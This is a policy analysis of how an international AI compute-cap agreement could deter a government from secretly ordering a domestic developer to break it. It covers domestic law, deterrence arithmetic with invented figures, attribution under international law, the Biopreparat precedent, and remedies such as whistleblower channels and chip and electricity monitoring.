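| Step | United States | China | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the order | The developer must generally accept a rated order | An intelligence agency can require "necessary" help, even without a written request | Whether either law covers an order to train a new frontier model |
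| Refusing | Willful refusal is a crime, and officials can also exclude the company from contracts | Officials may treat refusal as obstruction, and regulators can hold up the company's products | Whether an AI agreement gives the company a lawful reason to refuse |
| Going to court | A federal judge can hear the case, partly behind closed doors | The company can complain to the authorities, but the NIL has no procedure for a court challenge | Whether an American judge would block a classified order because it breaks an agreement |
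| Telling outsiders | Revealing classified information can be a crime | Revealing intelligence work is an offense | Whether an inspector's rights under the agreement would override secrecy laws |
| Facing liability later | Section 707 of the DPA protects the company from damages | The NIL gives no immunity, but officials are unlikely to punish obedience | Whether section 707 covers an order to do something Congress has banned |

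An American developer's chances in court would depend heavily on whether Congress had written the cap into domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without becoming law that American courts will enforce. If the agreement was only a promise between governments, the developer probably could not use it to resist the order.

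The developer would have a much better case if Congress had made training above the cap a crime. Under Justice Jackson's approach in the steel seizure case, a president who orders what Congress has forbidden is in the weakest position. Government lawyers would answer that Congress had also authorized rated orders, so a judge would have to decide which statute prevails. Judges often prefer a specific law to a general one, which would help the developer. But if the government invoked the state secrets privilege, the judge might never reach that question.

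A Chinese developer could base a similar argument on the phrase "according to law" in Article 7 of the NIL. If China had banned such training runs, officers who demanded one would arguably be acting outside the law, though the developer would still need someone willing to enforce that limit.

Courts in other countries might also hear claims against the developer, which could cite its government's orders as a defense, as Chinese vitamin C manufacturers did in the United States. American buyers sued the manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices. The companies argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's Commerce Ministry supported them in court. A jury found for the buyers in 2013, and the court entered a judgment of about $147 million after tripling the damages, as antitrust law requires. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that American judges need not treat a foreign government's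 account of its own law as conclusive. In 2021 an appeals court threw out the judgment, accepting that Chinese law had required the companies' conduct.

An AI developer could try the same defense in a foreign court, but it would have to prove that it had received an order. The Chinese vitamin makers had their government's support when they said publicly that they were under orders. A government running a secret AI project would probably instruct the developer to deny everything.

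### The arithmetic for the company

A penalty deters a company when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule:

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose a developer acting alone expects to gain $2 billion from a forbidden training run (all numbers here are invented). If its government detects the run, the developer will pay a $4 billion fine and $1 billion in damages and lose $3 billion in foreign business, for a total penalty of $8 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $4 billion, so the developer does better by staying under the cap.

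Now suppose the government orders the run. It waives the fine and blocks the lawsuits, leaving only the $3 billion in lost foreign business. It also closes the company's reporting channels, which reduces the chance of detection to 10%. Refusing would cost the developer $1.5 billion in lost contracts and delayed product approvals.

| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Acting alone | Under a secret order |
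|---|---|---|
| Gain from the run | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Penalty if detected | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 10% |
| Expected penalty | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Cost of refusing | 0 | 1.5 |
| Expected result of doing the run | −2.0 | +1.7 |
| Expected result of staying under the cap | 0 | −1.5 |

An order changes the condition for deterrence, because the company now also has to consider the cost of refusing:

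chance of detection × penalty > gain + cost of refusing.

In this example, the expected penalty is $0.3 billion, but it would have to exceed $3.5 billion to deter the company. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if discovery were certain, the company would lose only $3 billion in foreign business, which is less than it would give up by refusing.

The three parts of the order differ in their effects. If the government only threatened to punish refusal, and left the ordinary fines and reporting channels in place, the expected penalty of $4 billion would still deter the company. If it only waived the domestic penalties, the expected penalty would fall to $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion gain. Closing the reporting channels alone would reduce it to $0.8 billion. Other numbers could change this ranking, but a government that can promise impunity and secrecy may not need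 to threaten a company at all.

The calculation also assumes that the company is a single decision-maker with one set of financial interests. An executive who faces prison for refusing may care little about the company's foreign sales. An engineer who thinks the model is dangerous may refuse despite serious personal consequences, or may report the run even if the company profits from it.

### The arithmetic for the state

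Once the government has removed the company's reasons to refuse, deterrence depends on the government's own costs and benefits. Suppose its leaders value the model at $40 billion, mainly for the military advantage it might bring. If other countries discovered the forbidden training run, the state would lose $60 billion to sanctions and another $40 billion to a rival's retaliation, such as a forbidden run of its own. The agreement may also collapse, and if it was worth $15 billion a year to the state, ten years without it would cost $150 billion.

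The total cost of discovery is then $250 billion, and the government breaks even at a 16% chance of detection. At 10%, the expected cost is $25 billion, so the government goes ahead. At 20%, it is $50 billion, so the government is better off keeping its promise. Inspectors who doubled the chance of detection from 10% to 20% would therefore deter this government, but even certain detection would not deter the company under its orders.

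More than half of that deterrent comes from the value of the agreement. If the leaders thought the agreement would soon collapse anyway, discovery would cost them only $100 billion, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 40% to deter them. The same inspections therefore deter violations less when the agreement is weak.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) use game theory in *Verification for International AI Governance* to argue that two states have more reason to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other often, because each can punish the other later for cheating. This works only if they can detect cheating, and it works less well if one of them believes that a single violation will give it a lasting advantage. In the example above, a government that valued the forbidden model at more than $250 billion would go ahead even if discovery was certain.

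Leaders may not personally suffer these losses either. Sanctions hurt a country's businesses and households, often years after the decision. A president near the end of a term, or a party leader who can blame foreigners for the economic damage, may give national losses much less weight than their size in the table suggests.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

In international law, attribution means treating someone's conduct as the act of a state. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments often rely on these articles as a statement of customary law, though they are not a treaty.

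Article 8 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) fits the secret order best. It makes a state responsible for the conduct of people who are "in fact acting on the instructions of" that state, or under its direction or control. If the government told the developer to do the run, the run is legally the government's act, even if the developer is privately owned. The government cannot escape responsibility by citing a domestic law that allowed the order.

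*Article 5* (Viñuales and Hailes, 2026) discusses another rule, which covers companies that a state's law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a private prison company that lawfully detains people. Training a model is ordinarily a commercial activity, so this rule would fit the developer less well, unless the law had also given the developer some official function.

A company's conduct is harder to attribute to a state when officials push the company without instructing it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, because that would have required effective control over the particular operations. A government that subsidized a developer and hinted that it would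 welcome a larger model, but made no threats, might likewise deny responsibility for the forbidden training run.

An agreement can close much of this gap by making states responsible for failing to stop companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans members from permitting forbidden runs as well as conducting them, and a member that discovers one must halt it and report it to the coalition's technical body. A government that knew about the run would therefore be in breach even if nobody could prove that it gave the order. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia* (2007), holding that the Srebrenica genocide was not attributable to Serbia but that Serbia had broken its separate duty to try to prevent it.

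Other states would still need evidence that the government knew. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that controlling a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. But it also held that judges may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because the victim often can't gather evidence inside another state's territory. A month of heavy electricity use at a data center that the security services guard would be good circumstantial evidence, much stronger than the same use at an ordinary commercial site.

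A state responsible for a breach must stop it and repair the harm, and injured states can take proportionate countermeasures that do not involve force. These rules largely do not apply to the developer. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, covers only states and leaves aside the responsibility of organizations and other non-state entities. Foreign governments can still use their own laws to sanction the developer or bar it from buying chips.

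If the government denied giving an order, it could also blame the developer. It might announce an investigation, fine the developer and say the treaty had worked. The developer could not easily defend itself, because the document that would clear it might be a state secret. A cautious developer therefore has some reason to resist an oral order, or at least to ask for it in writing.

### Biopreparat

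The Soviet Union's Biopreparat agency is the best-known example of a state hiding treaty violations behind a civilian organization. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. In April 1974, less than a year before the treaty came into force, it created Biopreparat, supposedly to do civilian biotechnology work.

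The agency eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. It had five main research institutes for military work, three pilot plants and five production plants that could make civilian as well as military goods. Its scientists genetically engineered bacteria for weapons. Vaccines and medicines gave it a convincing reason to have the equipment, staff and dangerous microbes.

Western governments had some warning. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The plant was not part of Biopreparat, but the outbreak suggested that a weapons program existed, without revealing how large it was.

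That information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989, 15 years after the agency was created. He described a program ten times as large as Western intelligence services had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the agency's first deputy director, confirmed his account after moving to the United States in 1992.

The response was mild. American and British leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev but did not impose sanctions over the program, and the two sides arranged visits to several sites. Gorbachev was withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe and negotiating cuts in nuclear weapons at the time, so Western governments had more to lose by quarreling with him in public than in private.

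Detection is therefore only part of the deterrent. The state's calculation above depends on the chance that other countries will both discover a breach and punish it. If they have a 40% chance of discovering a breach but would punish it only half the time, the combined chance is 20%. Harack and colleagues describe another reason a government might stay silent, known as the disclosure dilemma. By revealing what it knows, the government may also reveal the spy or satellite it learned it from.

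The Soviet state owned Biopreparat, so its managers, unlike those of a private company under state orders, had no shareholders or foreign customers to consider. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspectors, and still has none. An AI agreement with inspections would probably do better, particularly because a large data center is harder to disguise than a laboratory. But inspectors would have little time to act, because the hypothetical developer needs only 29 days for its training run. A defector who came forward as soon as a year later could help other countries punish the breach, but could not help them prevent the training.

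### What verification proposals assume about companies

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements have mostly treated companies as part of the state being inspected. Harack and colleagues define the "Prover", the party that must demonstrate compliance, as a state, and assume it will follow the rules only to the extent that others could catch it breaking them. This assumption is sensible for a secret order because it does not rely on anyone in the country being honest. It also means that whether the developer wanted to break the rules matters little to their analysis.

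They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their main idea is to make data center equipment produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that bind a state to one record of the data its chips processed without revealing that data. The inspected state would later submit the data to a jointly monitored data center, where software would check that it matched the commitments and complied with the rules. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or firms' secrets.

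Harack and colleagues also distinguish between direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine the activity themselves, and indirect verification, in which they judge the work of the country's own regulator. Governments that want to protect secrets will tend to prefer indirect verification, but it would be a poor defense against a secret order because the regulator answers to the government that gave the order.

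*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that key leaders strongly support cooperation, and it leaves out enforcement and domestic regulation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also leaves enforcement strategies to future work. These limits are reasonable for technical papers, but a company's choice under a secret order depends largely on enforcement and domestic law. The papers are therefore more useful for judging the chance of detection than the penalty.

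Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, cover penalties in more detail. Their draft requires each member to create or empower an agency that can punish domestic researchers and organizations for forbidden research. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized training that breaks its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a developer cannot plead a harmless purpose.

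The draft's collective procedures, though, are weak against a breach by the United States or China. Its governing council begins with those two countries as the only members and decides by consensus. The accused government could therefore block an inspection of its own suspected data center, a formal finding that it had broken the agreement, and any call for sanctions.

The draft gets around this deadlock by letting a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, though the member should normally try milder measures such as sanctions first. Much of the deterrent against either leading power is therefore the other's readiness to act alone. This could work between two nuclear powers that watch each other closely, but a threat to bomb a data center over one training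 run might not be believable.

### Four ways to restore deterrence

#### A duty to pass domestic law

An agreement could require every member to make forbidden training runs illegal for companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for chemical weapons. Under *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states. It must also pass "penal legislation" to enforce the ban and apply the penalties to its citizens abroad. The penalties may be criminal or administrative, according to the OPCW, which carries out the Convention. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)*, an early draft of an AI treaty, took some of its principles from the Convention.

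Such a duty would be especially useful in the United States, because the developer in the hypothetical case could tell a judge that the rated order required it to commit a crime. Otherwise it could cite only a promise between governments. Officials might also find it harder to recruit engineers and lawyers for a project that Congress had expressly banned.

The main objection is that the government giving the order also controls the prosecutors. It can decline to bring a case, and its law may contain exceptions. The U.S. Congress made it illegal to willfully refuse an authorized chemical weapons inspection, but the president can still turn inspectors away under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019).

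An AI agreement could forbid members from writing such exceptions. Senators might then reject the agreement, because many military and intelligence agencies use AI chips for work unrelated to the cap. In China, a domestic ban would help the developer less, since there is no court to enforce it.

#### No immunity for ordered violations

The second remedy would prevent governments from excusing companies that break the agreement because a state ordered them to. Members would have to keep fines and lawsuits available against these companies, and provisions such as section 707 of the DPA would not shield them from liability for forbidden training runs. The 1984 Convention against Torture has a comparable rule for individuals, who cannot justify torture by citing an order from a superior or a public authority.

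In 1947, American judges in Nuremberg considered how far state pressure excused Friedrich Flick and other managers of his steel and coal group for using forced laborers, whom the Nazi government supplied along with production quotas. The judges accepted that several managers had acted out of necessity, because refusing could have brought severe punishment. But they convicted Flick and one colleague on the forced labor charge because the two had sought a larger share of production and the workers for it. The same distinction would suit an AI agreement, which could give a developer that obeyed under a credible threat a lighter penalty than one that asked its government for the order.

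The main objection is that a later government can restore the immunity. After the September 11 attacks, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency conduct surveillance without warrants, and customers sued them. In 2008 Congress protected the companies from those lawsuits if officials had assured them in writing that the program was lawful. The Ninth Circuit upheld the main part of that law in 2011. An AI company that received a secret order today could reasonably hope that Congress would do the same for it, and a president could pardon its executives for any federal crimes.

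Scher and colleagues mention that states could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This could expose individual researchers to prosecution abroad, a penalty that would be harder for one government to cancel. However, neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court, so the main risk to their citizens would be arrest while traveling.

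The rule could also be unfair. A Chinese manager might be punished at home for refusing a state order and abroad for obeying it. If the threat at home is more immediate, the foreign penalty will make the manager's situation worse without changing the decision.

#### A protected channel to inspectors

A third remedy would let the company or its employees report an order directly to international inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to protect whistleblowers and their families from dismissal, prosecution and travel restrictions. It would void nondisclosure agreements that prevent such reports. Members would also have to offer whistleblowers asylum and help them travel safely.

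These provisions would require large changes to existing secrecy laws. The United States would have to let an employee with a security clearance reveal a classified training run to foreign inspectors. China would have to let AI specialists leave the country after they had accused it of breaking a treaty. Either government might agree to the provisions in general and then classify a project in a way that made reporting it risky.

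Numbers explain why a channel could still be valuable. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> = 87%.

But a government can restrict the project to a few carefully selected people. If 30 people know and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does falls to about 6%.

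Harack and colleagues' main objection to relying on whistleblowers is that a state can hide a violation from them, threaten their families or hire loyal people. They consider a scheme in which designated employees would regularly visit a neutral place and answer a single question about compliance. Inspectors would see only the combined answers, so no one could tell who had reported a breach. But the state could still keep anyone who knew about the violation out of the scheme. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programs can help in open settings such as academic research, but not in secret government projects.

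A developer trained to make commercial products may fall between these extremes. A new laboratory would be easier for its government to control than a company whose engineers already know one another and would notice if 10,000 chips became unavailable for a month.

The second and third remedies would work better together. In the company's calculation, restoring the full $8 billion penalty with the chance of detection still at 10% would raise the expected penalty to only $0.8 billion. Restoring the 50% chance of detection with the penalty still at $3 billion would raise it to $1.5 billion. Neither is close to the $3.5 billion needed. If both remedies worked perfectly, the expected penalty would be $4 billion, just enough to deter the company. That margin would disappear if the government raised the cost of refusing by another $0.5 billion.

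#### Checks on chips and electricity

The fourth remedy is to look for physical signs of a run that neither the company nor its staff can hide. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Satellite images, sales records and electricity use can help locate the chips.

Such checks could deter the state even when the company had no choice, but their value depends heavily on the size of the cap. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips. The table assumes 40% utilization and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

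| H100 chips | Electricity use | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A secret data center with 1,000 chips would be far too small for intelligence services to expect to find, yet it could reach the draft's cap in a month. If the cap were 10<sup>26</sup>, the same site would need eight years. A lower cap forbids more of the dangerous runs but is harder to check from a distance.

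Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by controlling much smaller groups of chips. Each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days and update its list of chips every 90 days. But each member would compile its own list, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own search for chips, as a government planning a secret run would want to do.

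Records from foreign suppliers provide a partial check. Harack and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of those chips. A government that can order its own developers to keep quiet has much less power over a supplier abroad. The check would weaken if a country made more of its own chips, which China is trying to do.

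The main objection is that chips and electricity show how much computing a site could do, but not what it did. A declared data center with 100,000 chips could pass the cap in seven hours and serve ordinary customers for the rest of the month, and its electricity bill might look normal. Harack and colleagues therefore consider outside observation useful mainly for finding undeclared sites and checking declarations. To learn what the chips had computed, inspectors would need equipment inside the data center, and the host government would have to let them in.

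*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines more than 20 methods into six layers of checks, but warns that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts such methods partly by whether the suspected country must give access. When a state orders the violation, that distinction is more useful than whether the company cooperates, because a developer may be willing to admit inspectors when its government is not. Under the draft's consensus rule, the United States or China, if suspected, could block a challenge inspection by voting against it.

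The Chemical Weapons Convention makes refusal harder. A member can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. But no government requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources, provoking a request in return or finding nothing. An AI agreement could adopt the same voting rule, but the rule would deter a government from issuing a secret order only if that government believed its rivals would request inspections.
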